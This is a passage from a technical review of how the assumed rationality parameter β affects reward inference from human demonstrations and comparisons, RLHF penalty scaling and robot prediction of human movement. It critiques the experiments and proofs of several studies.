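The two groups also seem to disagree about other errors. Hong and colleagues show that a small mistake about the person's discount factor leads to a small KL divergence, and so to a limited reward error. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest such mistake can be disastrous. The results differ because Hong and colleagues require that a unique reward fits best, which excludes the very large shaping terms that make small mistakes disastrous. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this requirement and that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues themselves give a small navigation task where the requirement fails, because moving up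 is optimal when the reward parameter is low or high but not in between.

The bound for the discount factor is also too loose to be useful on its own. With five actions, rewards of at most 4 and both discount factors close to 0.98, it allows the KL divergence to be up to about 100,000 times the difference between the two discount factors. The case for optimism therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

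In the simplest experiments, a simulated person moved on a grid and slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. They could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. The person either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. The observer had to infer the value of the goal. On three maps, the error in the observer's estimate rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

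Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where the player lands a spacecraft and the observer infers where the landing pad is. One simulated player misjudged the power of the engines and another was still learning to play. The researchers also recorded ten people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. They trained a policy to imitate these people, used it as the demonstrator, and mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal policy to create a series of human models. The more closely the model matched the demonstrator, the smaller the error in the inferred location of the pad. This is encouraging, but the improved models contained the policy that generated the data, which a researcher trying to improve a model of real people would not have.

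None of these experiments varied β, and each inferred only one number, so they could not show whether a wrong β distorts the relative sizes of several weights. In the grid, the waypoint's reward was fixed at 1, so the observer could not compensate for a wrong β by rescaling all the rewards and would have misjudged the goal's value. In the landing game, a wrong β would mainly change how closely the model's predicted landings cluster around the pad, and might hardly change the estimate of the pad's location.

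## Experiments with wrong and fitted rationality levels

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found in simulations that a wrong fixed temperature makes the inferred reward worse. Later, in 2022, Ghosal and colleagues asked whether an observer can safely set β to 1 by default or should measure it first. They varied the person's β, the type of feedback and the kind of mistake, and also ran a small test with real people.

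The simulated people move around a 10 by 10 grid of coloured tiles with a goal in one corner. Each of the four colours has its own reward, so a reward function is a list of four numbers. A person can demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or choose where a robot should stop along its planned route (an emergency stop). To estimate β, the observer assigns four known reward functions and collects five pieces of feedback on each. The observer then collects five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward function and estimates it by averaging 1,000 candidates, weighted by their posterior probability.

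Ghosal and colleagues compared three versions of this procedure, using the fitted β, a default of 1 and the true β. They measured regret:

regret = 1 − (earned − random)/(best − random)

Here "earned" is the true reward from the behaviour that is best under the inferred reward, "random" is the true reward from moving at random, and "best" is the highest reward possible. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than moving at random.

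All 1,000 candidates and the true reward have length one, so a wrong β distorts the relative values of the colours instead of only rescaling the reward, and the theorems of Skalse and Abate don't apply. Adding candidates of other lengths would remove some of the harm, but the observer would then have to learn the length from the same five pieces of feedback, whereas calibration supplies that information in advance.

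### Too high is worse than too low

The fitted β worked about as well as the true one for all three types of feedback. The default of β = 1 was much worse when people were far noisier than that value implies. When people were less noisy than it implies, the default's regret was almost as low as that of the other two. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that an observer who can't estimate β well should err on the low side.

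The reported mean errors in the fitted β are 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. The figure for comparisons looks surprisingly small. Even if every question had the ideal difference in reward, 20 comparisons would estimate β with a standard error of about 34% of its value. An average error of 0.06 would therefore need a true β of about 0.2 or less, unless errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A small error is easier to believe for demonstrations, because each one contains many choices.

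Underestimating β did not increase regret, but it did increase a second measure of error, the squared distance between the inferred and true weights. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that this is because adding a constant to every reward can leave behaviour unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewards stop at the goal, so adding a constant to each tile's reward affects whether it is worth lingering before reaching it.

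The averaging gives a simpler explanation. For a comparison, let x be the features of the chosen route minus those of the rejected one. If the assumed β is small, the probability of the choice is close to 1/2 + βw·x/4. Multiplying over all comparisons gives a likelihood proportional to 1 + (β/2)w·Σx. If the candidates cover the four-dimensional sphere evenly, the posterior average is then

average w = (β/8) Σx

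As β falls further, this average gets shorter but keeps the same direction. As long as no other reward has a fixed size, the best route depends only on that direction, so regret stays the same while the squared distance grows. At a very low β, the observer adds up the person's choices with equal weight, which is crude but limits the effect of any one mistake.

A very high β has the opposite effect. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward is then roughly −β times the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best options under that reward. The observer therefore looks for the reward that minimizes this total. With five pieces of feedback from a noisy person, that reward can easily be wrong.

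This advice to err low depends on how the method limits the size of the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments to request demonstrations in. They allow weights of any length up to a known maximum, so too low a β is the riskier error, as with the upper limits in the previous section. Their main analysis assumes a known temperature, but they state that their guarantees still hold with a wrong one, with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

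### Three propositions about overestimation

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. According to the first, if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward maximises the likelihood whatever finite β the observer assumes, so underestimating that person's β would be harmless.

The proof doesn't work, because it leaves out the sum in the denominator of the choice rule. It also wrongly assumes that if the person's chosen option is the best one under the true reward, then the true reward must value that option more highly than other candidate rewards do. Ghosal and colleagues kept the same proof in the version published in 2023.

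Two options are enough for a counterexample. Let A have the features (1, 0) and B the features (0, 1), and let the true weights be (0.8, 0.6). A's reward is higher by 0.2, so a perfect chooser picks A. With an assumed β of 1, this choice has a probability of 55% under the true weights and 73% under the weights (1, 0). The likelihood rises with A's margin over B, so among weights of length one it is highest at (0.71, −0.71), where the choice has a probability of 80%.

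Collecting more data does not always bring the estimate closer to the true weights. In the two-feature example from the previous section, each question tests one feature, and the true weights are again (0.8, 0.6). A perfect chooser picks the option with the extra feature every time. For any positive finite β, the best-fitting weights of length one are therefore (0.71, 0.71), however many answers the observer collects. The proposition holds only at β = 0, where all rewards tie, and in the limit of infinite β, where all rewards consistent with the choices tie. This problem affects the proof more than the practical advice, since (0.71, 0.71) is only 8 degrees from the true weights and would often lead to the same behaviour.

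The second proposition states that the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues prove this only for the two extremes, β = 0 and infinite β, and it can fail in between. Take the same choice of A over B, and suppose the only candidates are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), equally likely at first:

| Assumed β | Probability of (0.8, 0.6) | Probability of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
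| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 49.5% | 50.5% |

As β increases, confidence rises and then falls, because at high β both candidates predict the choice almost perfectly. But when the record contains mistakes, a high β usually produces overconfidence.

The third proposition explains why, and its proof is sound. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best by an amount g, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg). With g = 1, the limit is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.000045 at β = 10. (The probability need not fall steadily, as Ghosal and colleagues' wording suggests. The chance of picking a good second-best option from a long list rises with β at first.)

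Suppose a person with a true β of 1 answers the same question five times, and its two options differ in reward by 1. The person will give three or more wrong answers 12% of the time. If exactly three are wrong, an observer deciding between the true reward and its reverse will favour the reverse, whatever β the observer assumes. Assuming a β of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for the reverse, and further answers can easily reverse them, while assuming a β of 10 gives odds of 22,000 to 1.

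### People with systematic biases

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people discount later rewards too heavily. People with an extremal bias judge an experience by its most intense moment instead of its total reward. Optimists exaggerate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists exaggerate the chance of bad ones. Each simulated person chooses with β = 1 given their distorted values, so no single β describes them correctly. A third observer, used as a benchmark, knows the exact bias.

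Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias. It also helped when the researchers combined the two, each at a strength of 0.5:

| Observer's model | Average regret | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Exact bias | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The standard errors are large because each average comes from about 20 runs. The difference between the first two rows is probably real, but the experiment can't show whether knowing the exact bias adds anything in this case.

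A fitted β helps because it treats the effects of a bias as noise. Suppose someone with a β of 1 values a reward at half its size if it comes one step later. Half of their choices are between a reward of 1 now and nothing, and the other half are between 1 now and 3 a step later. They take the 1 over nothing 73% of the time and wait for the 3 62% of the time. An observer who assumes no discounting and a β of 1 would predict that they wait 88% of the time. Calibrating β on these choices gives 0.40, which predicts 60% for the first choice and 69% for the second. Neither prediction is exact, but the observer no longer treats every refusal to wait as strong evidence that the later reward is small.

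When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5 for myopic demonstrators, the results came closer to those with a fitted β. Raising the default to 5 made them worse. Fitting β also helped substantially with comparisons by myopic people, though over a narrower range of discount factors. It made little difference for emergency stops. In a small driving simulator, fitting β improved the inferred rewards for both myopia and extremal bias.

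For optimism, fitting β gave no improvement. One reason is that the best-fitting β varied a lot between rewards, so a value calibrated on some rewards didn't carry over to others. Another is that no combination of reward and β could reproduce the behaviour of extreme optimists. In the model, optimists multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(ωv), where v is the outcome's value and ω measures optimism. At ω = 40, the highest level mentioned, if one outcome is better than another by only 0.1, its odds relative to the other increase about 55-fold.

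Neither explanation is complete. For people with a discount factor of 0.1, the best β was nearly the same for every reward and the noisy model fitted their behaviour well, yet an observer using the fitted β still did worse than one who knew the bias. To find out why, Ghosal and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the biased policy and the noisy policies that other rewards would produce. Where fitting failed, these noisy policies were all about equally far from the biased policy. Very different rewards then explain the behaviour about equally well, and the observer can't distinguish them by choosing a different β.

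In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight departures from perfect choice, using models of bias from earlier work. They ran the simulations in 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards. They measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward. An observer who learns nothing and keeps a uniform prior has a log loss of log 64, or about 4.16.

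An observer who treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could do worse than that. In a small grid example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because their plans don't reach the more distant one. The observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. Observers often did much better when they assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or when they mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse.

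Chan and colleagues conclude that it can be better to skip inference than to assume noisy rationality. Their experiment shows this for β = 10 but not for the noisy model in general. As the assumed β approaches zero, the observer ignores the behaviour and the log loss returns to the prior's 4.16, so a well-chosen β need not do worse than the prior. Log loss also penalises overconfidence heavily, reaching 13.8 when the observer gives the true reward a probability of one in a million. The candidate rewards came from a fixed grid, which limited how far the observer could compensate for a high β with smaller rewards. Some of the loss that Chan and colleagues attribute to the wrong kind of model may therefore come from the wrong β.

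They also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour to an observer who knows the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook off the road when speed mattered enough, which let the observer rule out about half the possibilities. An observer who fits β to such a driver treats this pattern as noise, so fitting β can limit the harm from a bias but can't use the information the bias provides.

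### Choosing which feedback to request

When an observer can choose between types of feedback, β affects both which type they request and how they interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much each type was expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward, assuming the person was equally rational when giving each type. Demonstrations were the most informative for careful people, and comparisons were the most informative for noisy people.

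The reversal comes from the number of options. A demonstrator chooses from all possible actions, many of which reveal little about the reward, and a noisy demonstrator often picks one of those. The observer can design a comparison so that either answer is informative, but it may test a feature the person doesn't care about. Comparisons were always better in a simplified example with one relevant feature, but with several features, the better type could depend on β.

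Ghosal and colleagues tested what happens when β differs between types of feedback, setting the true values to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. If two options differ in reward by 0.2, a person with a β of 0.1 picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and a person with a β of 10 picks it 88% of the time. The researchers gave the observer either the correct values or a default of 1, separately for choosing the type of feedback and for interpreting it.

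In this case, the correct β values mattered most for choosing which type of feedback to request. An observer who assumes β = 1 throughout expects to learn too much from demonstrations and too little from comparisons. Once the observer was asking for comparisons, interpreting them with β = 1 did less damage, since that value is an underestimate for comparisons.

Two further settings, both with a default β that was too high for every feedback type, gave different results. In one, the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops, and the default was 10. The observer still mostly requested demonstrations, which were the best type, so its choice of feedback suffered little. But treating those demonstrations as nearly perfect made the inferred reward much worse. In the other setting, comparisons were the most reliable type, and β mattered both for choosing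 feedback and for inferring the reward. A rule such as starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons could therefore work well for one person and badly for another.

### The study with seven people

Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then gave feedback on the same kind of grid. They saw the reward for each colour and the 250 points for reaching the goal on the screen. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

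For each of the five rewards, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four and then inferred the fifth. This gave 35 trials. They compared the fitted β with a β of 1 using paired t-tests:

| Feedback | p-value |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Chosen by the observer from both | 0.0001 |

Fitting β helped for demonstrations, and it helped most when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no clear difference for comparisons alone, where people made few mistakes. This matches the simulations, in which underestimating β did little harm.

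The p-values overstate the evidence because the 35 trials come from only seven people, and each person's five calibrations share most of their data. If we count each person once, a two-sided sign test would give p = 1/64 even if all seven improved. The result for demonstrations would also miss the usual 5% threshold after a standard correction for three tests.

The design also favoured calibration, because people worked with the same grid, controls and kind of assigned reward when the observer fitted β and when it tested β. The study therefore supports measuring β when a person's skill in a task is poor and stable, but it gives little evidence about whether a β from an assigned task carries over to the person's own reward. Everyone also gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between the two.

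### Later tests with demonstrations

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with more people. The closest large study, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. It used 10,000 short segments of behaviour for most types, whereas Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback. It compared types of feedback and levels of noise but did not compare fitted with wrong values of β, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the asymmetry.

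Their results do suggest caution about how to measure harm. Adding noise generally lowered the correlation between the learned and true rewards, but a moderate amount sometimes improved the behaviour of an agent trained on the learned reward. For a simulated humanoid, rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward but still produced nearly expert movement. A wrong β could likewise distort a reward in ways that matter in one task but not another. Measuring regret on a grid of four colours isn't enough to show how often this happens.

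Recent methods for learning from demonstrations often still take β as given. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations and has been applied to video games. It uses the Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed β and a prior over rewards, and the prior limits how much the reward can rescale to compensate for an error in β.

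One of their formulas also suggests why such an error can be hard to notice. They approximate the predicted choice between two actions by replacing β with

β/√(1 + 3β²u/π²)

where u is the observer's remaining variance about the difference in value between the actions. Suppose the expected difference is 1. If u is also 1, a β of 2 predicts that the person picks the better action 79% of the time, and a β of 10 predicts 86%. If u is only 0.01, the predictions are 88% and 99.98%. Early in learning, the observer's uncertainty hides most of the disagreement between the two values of β, so predicting the first few choices well is weak evidence that the assumed β is right.

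### A separate β for each comparison

Human comparisons also help to train language models. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to make this process resist common errors of judgement. In one well-known error, people think someone is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller", although everyone in the first group is also in the second.

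Their method asks another language model to judge how likely it is that each preferred answer reflects a bias. If this score is b, the comparison gets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − b)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. For the larger of their two datasets, t is 0.4 and k is 30. A comparison with a score of 0.3 therefore has a β of 0.95, and one with a score of 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

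The datasets consist of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29. No annotators chose between the answers. Horter and colleagues simulated them by including each question several times, usually with three comparisons in which the biased answer wins and one in which the correct answer wins. They then measured how often the trained model gave the correct answer:

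| Training on CogBias, correct to biased preferences | β = 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model answered 42.4% correctly before this training. With three biased preferences for each correct one, training failed almost completely for all fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1, and also for a random β for each question. On BRU, the adjusted method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for the fixed values, though the test set had only 21 questions.

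These failures follow directly from the choice rule. Let D be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the biased one. With one correct preference at β_c and three biased ones at β_b, the log-likelihood is

log s(β_c D) + 3 log s(−β_b D)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its slope at D = 0 is (β_c − 3β_b)/2, and the curve has a single peak, so the correct answer gets the higher score only if β_c is more than three times β_b. Any fixed β makes the two equal. The best D is then −1.10/β, which is −1.10 at β = 1 and −11 at β = 0.1. Lowering β for the whole dataset makes the learned preference for the biased answer larger in scale without reversing it. With equal numbers of correct and biased preferences, the best D is zero, which fits the 47.9% in the table.

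The same condition explains the low accuracy Horter and colleagues found when they based β only on whether a question was likely to provoke a bias. Correct and biased preferences on the same question then had the same β, and accuracy on BRU was 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when they based β only on the preferred answer.

In this method, β mainly weights the evidence. When two scores are close, a comparison moves them in proportion to its β. It no longer measures how careful a person is, because the same annotator has a high β when the judge approves of an answer and a low one when it doesn't. The extra information comes from the judge, so the method's success depends on how well the judge can recognise the biased answer. Compared with training at β = 1, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, and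 by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

Poor judges did no further damage, which Horter and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but a model that is right less than 2% of the time has little room to get worse. The researchers also helped the judge by using 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse its scores where it was systematically wrong, and by tuning k and t on questions with known answers. To test sensitivity to a worse judge, they added noise to its scores and recalculated the β values, but did not train new models with the new values.

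Real annotators' biases might also be harder to correct. Each simulated preference is between a known correct answer and a known biased one, but a person may prefer an answer for several reasons at once, and a judge could mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Lowering β would then give less weight to that person's preferences on the questions where they differ from the judge.

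## Uses of a learned reward in which its scale matters

If a machine only maximises a learned reward, the reward's scale doesn't affect which plan it chooses. A plan that earns more than another under R also earns more under 3R, so the best plan stays the same. A wrong β that only multiplies the reward by β_true/β_assumed is therefore harmless in this case. It can lead to a worse choice when the decision also depends on something that doesn't scale with the learned reward, such as a cost, a training penalty or another person's reward.

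### Adding a known cost

Suppose a navigation program learns from a courier's route choices how much the courier values a quiet road. The courier doesn't pay for fuel and ignores it, so the programmer adds its cost afterwards. The quiet road is worth £2 to the courier but uses £3 more fuel, so the program should select the other road. The courier's β is 1 per pound, so the courier takes the quiet road 88% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2. If the programmer sets β to 0.5 per pound instead, the program infers a value of £4 and selects the quiet road.

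| | True reward | Reward learned with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the quiet road | £2 | £4 |
| Extra fuel | £3 | £3 |
| Net value | −£1 | £1 |
| Route chosen | busy | quiet |

In general, the program maximises (β_true/β_assumed)R − C, where C is the cost. Multiplying by β_assumed/β_true doesn't change which route is best, and gives

R − (β_assumed/β_true)C

If the observer assumes half the true β, the program therefore counts every cost at half its size. Assuming twice the true β doubles the costs the program counts, so it rejects routes that are worth their fuel. The decision changes only if the cost lies between the true value and the learned one, here between £2 and £4.

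This limits the advice from Ghosal and colleagues to err on the low side when guessing β. All their candidate rewards had the same length, so a low β couldn't inflate them. If the length can vary, a low β inflates the learned reward, and any penalty the programmer adds for dangerous actions will be too small relative to it. In that case it is safer to guess too high.

A programmer can avoid the problem by learning both terms from the same choices. If the courier did pay for fuel, β would multiply both the value of quiet and the cost of fuel, and would cancel from their ratio. The programmer can also replace the cost with a limit. The quietest route that uses at most £1 of extra fuel is the same at any reward scale, though someone has to choose the limit.

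### Penalties in language-model training

After fitting a reward r to people's comparisons of answers, developers often train a language model to score highly without moving far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual objective. For a given prompt, the trained model chooses answer y with probability π(y) and the reference model with probability π_ref(y). Training maximises

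average of r(y) under π − λ KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Halpern and colleagues write 1/β for λ. Their β describes the training and has nothing to do with how carefully people choose.)

To find the best policy, define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

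λ log Z − λ KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ).

Now suppose the developer assumed the wrong β when fitting the reward. The learned reward is (β_true/β_assumed)r, and dividing it by λ gives

(β_true/β_assumed) r/λ = r/(λ β_assumed/β_true)

With a penalty weight of λ, the learned reward produces the same exponent as the correct reward would with a weight of λ × β_assumed/β_true. If the developer assumes half the true β, the penalty has half its intended strength.

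For example, suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 20% of the time, the true difference in reward is 0.2, and λ is 0.1. Training should raise that share to 65%. If the annotators' β is 2 but the developer assumes it is 1, the learned difference is 0.4 and the share rises to 93%. Doubling λ to 0.2 brings the share back to 65%.

A developer who tries many values of λ and keeps the model that people like best therefore gets the same model whatever β they assumed. A wrong β matters more to a developer who copies λ from another project. With β set to 1, more consistent annotators produce larger rewards, so the same λ lets the trained model move further from the reference.

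Tuning λ can't correct the error when β varies across the data. Suppose annotators have a β of 2 when they compare programming answers and 0.5 when they compare poems. In both cases the better answer has a true reward advantage of 1, and the reference model gives it half the time. With the correct rewards and λ = 0.5, training would raise its share to 88%. A developer who assumes β = 1 throughout learns differences of 2 and 0.5 instead:

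| λ | Better programming answer | Better poem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |

No single value of λ gives 88% in both columns. A separate λ for each kind of prompt could, but choosing them correctly requires knowing the ratio of the two β values. The same problem arises if β is constant for each annotator but different annotators judge the two kinds of prompt.

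According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the annotators' individual votes with the majority vote before they fit the reward. If a single ranking of the responses agrees with every majority vote, the labels look like those of an annotator who never errs. The size of the learned reward then depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large rewards, and λ has to compensate for that too.

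### Averaging over people and candidate rewards

Suppose three people share a kitchen robot that picks one of two menus by adding up their learned rewards. Two of them prefer menu A by 1 each, and the third prefers menu B by 1.5, so the true total favours A by 0.5. But the third person chooses more consistently, with a β of 2 where the others have a β of 1. An observer who assumes a β of 1 for everyone infers that the third person prefers B by 3. The learned total then favours B by 1, so the robot picks B.

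Rescaling everyone's reward to the same size would bring back menu A, but it would also give someone who barely cares about dinner as much influence as someone with a severe allergy. The choices can't show whether this is fair, because they don't reveal how much each person has at stake.

Developers of language models usually fit one reward to everyone's answers instead of averaging separate rewards. Halpern and colleagues explain which ranking results when data are ample and each answer can have any reward. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero for answer y gives

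average of s(r(y) − r(z)) = average share of people who prefer y to z

where s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and both averages run over randomly drawn alternatives z. The left side rises with r(y), so the fitted reward ranks answers by how often they win against a random alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda score.

More consistent people still have more influence on this ranking, but nobody can have more than a person who always picks the same answer. Suppose one person prefers answer B to answer A, and β times the reward difference is 5, so they pick B 99.3% of the time. For other people, who prefer A, the product is 0.5, and they pick A 62% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, five of these people are enough to give A the higher pooled reward. If separate rewards were fitted at β = 1 and then averaged, it would take eleven.

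Scale also matters when an observer averages over several possible rewards for a single person. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone prefers A to B by 4 with a β of 0.5, and a 70% chance that they prefer B to A by 1 with a β of 2. The average reward favours A by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, although they probably prefer B. The less likely explanation outweighs the other because the person in it is careless and has a lot at stake. Averaging the products of β and reward would favour B by 0.8, but this treats β as equal in both explanations.

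### Predicting a noisy person

Predicting what someone will do next requires only the product of β and the reward, but that product must be accurate because it determines how widely the predicted movements spread.

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this to make a small flying robot more cautious when a nearby person moves unexpectedly. In the robot's fixed reward model, the person wants to walk to a known goal by the shortest path. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observed movement, much as Carreno-Medrano and colleagues did for pairs of weights and temperature. Between updates, it makes the probabilities slightly more equal, so that older movements gradually count for less.

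A simplified version shows how quickly the estimate can change. Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal and takes a one-metre step in one of four directions. The value of a step is minus its length, minus the remaining distance to the goal:

| Step | Probability with β = 0.05 | Probability with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 26% | 99.997% |
| To the left | 25% | 0.0017% |
| To the right | 25% | 0.0017% |
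| Away from the goal | 24% | 0.0000002% |

A step towards the goal multiplies the odds of β = 10 against β = 0.05 by about 3.8. A step to the side divides them by about 15,000, which more than cancels seven steps towards the goal, so the robot loses confidence much faster than it gains it.

To predict where the person will be, the robot applies the choice rule repeatedly for each β and weights the results by that β's current probability. A low β spreads the predicted positions in every direction. The robot rejects any point on its path where it estimates a collision probability above 1%, so it leaves the person more room when β is low. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" for this reason. The reward model badly explains the path of a person who walks around a spill that the robot can't see, even though that person isn't irrational.

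The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated robot crossed the same room. They compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots were about equally safe and fast.
- When people avoided a coffee spill missing from the model, the robot that updated β usually stayed further from them than the other two did, and it also arrived sooner.
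- When people visited two known goals and then returned to the start, which was not on the robot's list of goals, all three kept similar distances. The robot that updated β was several seconds faster.

These results support updating β rather than fixing it at an extreme value, but they don't show that updating beats a well-chosen constant, because the researchers tested no fixed value between 0.05 and 10. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so ten independent moments at 1% would carry a collision risk of almost 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, and they rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

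### How long detection takes

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) studies how quickly such a robot could detect that its model is wrong. It treats the robot's belief about β as a state that the person's movements change, and searches for the sequence of movements that changes it fastest. The robot considers only β = 0 and β = 1, starts by giving them equal probability, and has to become 90% sure that β is 0.

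In a simulated bookshop, with an observation every 0.45 seconds, detection took between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. In that time, the system made two to six observations and a person walking at the assumed 0.6 metres per second covered 0.5 to 1.6 metres. Detection was quick near the door, the assumed goal, because the space was open and a person could walk directly away from the door. It was slow in a cramped corner, where every possible movement was consistent with heading for the door.

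A robot that starts with more trust in its model takes longer to detect that the model is wrong. If it starts with equal probabilities, the movements have to favour β = 0 by 9 to 1. If it starts 90% sure that the model is right, they have to favour β = 0 by 81 to 1, which is twice as much evidence on the logarithmic scale. These are best cases, since real people don't choose their movements to expose a robot's errors. Bajcsy and colleagues recommend extra caution in confined spaces.

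### From walking models to neural networks

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the same idea to a neural network that predicts how a human driver will steer and accelerate. The network outputs a normal distribution over the driver's actions, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and has no explicit reward. The method replaces Σ with Σ/β, so the prediction is unchanged at β = 1 and its standard deviation doubles at β = 0.25.

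The new distribution still follows the exponential choice rule. For a single action u with variance σ², it is proportional to exp(−β(u − μ)²/(2σ²)), so β multiplies a reward that falls with the squared distance from the predicted action μ.

The method updates the probabilities of a low and a high β and averages the two values, weighted by those probabilities, so β can vary continuously. The set of places the other car could reach changes with β, and recalculating it on the road would be too slow. Nakamura and Bansal therefore train another neural network in advance to give the set for any β. In their main example, a human driver makes an unexpected U-turn. The autonomous car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would without adjusting β, and stops in time.

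Computing speed also limited robots that have to infer a person's goal and β together. Fisac and colleagues had already described the joint update, which keeps a probability for every pair of goal and β. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs this update on a graphics processor. The program draws 8,192 pairs according to the current probabilities and simulates a walk for each in parallel.

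With ten goals and five values of β, the program predicts ten steps ahead for one person about 125 times a second on a graphics processor. The researchers report that this is 300 times faster than an ordinary processor, but they were comparing it with uncompiled Python code. Compiled code on the ordinary processor took 0.229 seconds, compared with 0.008 seconds on the graphics processor, so the hardware accounts for a factor of about 29.

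The researchers then tested a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. At first it was too cautious, because people's predicted positions filled most of the free space. They fixed this by excluding fast movement from the predictions for anyone standing still. They report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People often changed course in response to the robot, whereas the model assumes they ignore it. The tests show that joint inference can run fast enough for a crowded room, but they don't measure how much safety it adds, because they included no robot with a fixed β.

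The reward's form also affects whether one β can describe a whole walk. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the reward falls with the squared distance to the goal. (The printed formula uses the position before the step, which would make the goal cancel out of the choice rule, so the position after the step is presumably intended.) Five metres from the goal, the reward for a one-metre step towards it is 20 higher than for a one-metre step away, but at one metre the difference is only 4. With β = 0.5, the log-odds of stepping towards the goal rather than away fall from 10 to 2 as the person approaches. With plain distance, the reward difference is 2 in both places.

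### Moving a reward to a new environment

A hospital might learn a reward from expert doctors and then use it to choose treatments for patients whose illness develops differently. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this kind of transfer in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They call the experts' environment the source and the new one the target, which may have different dynamics, a different discount factor and a different temperature.

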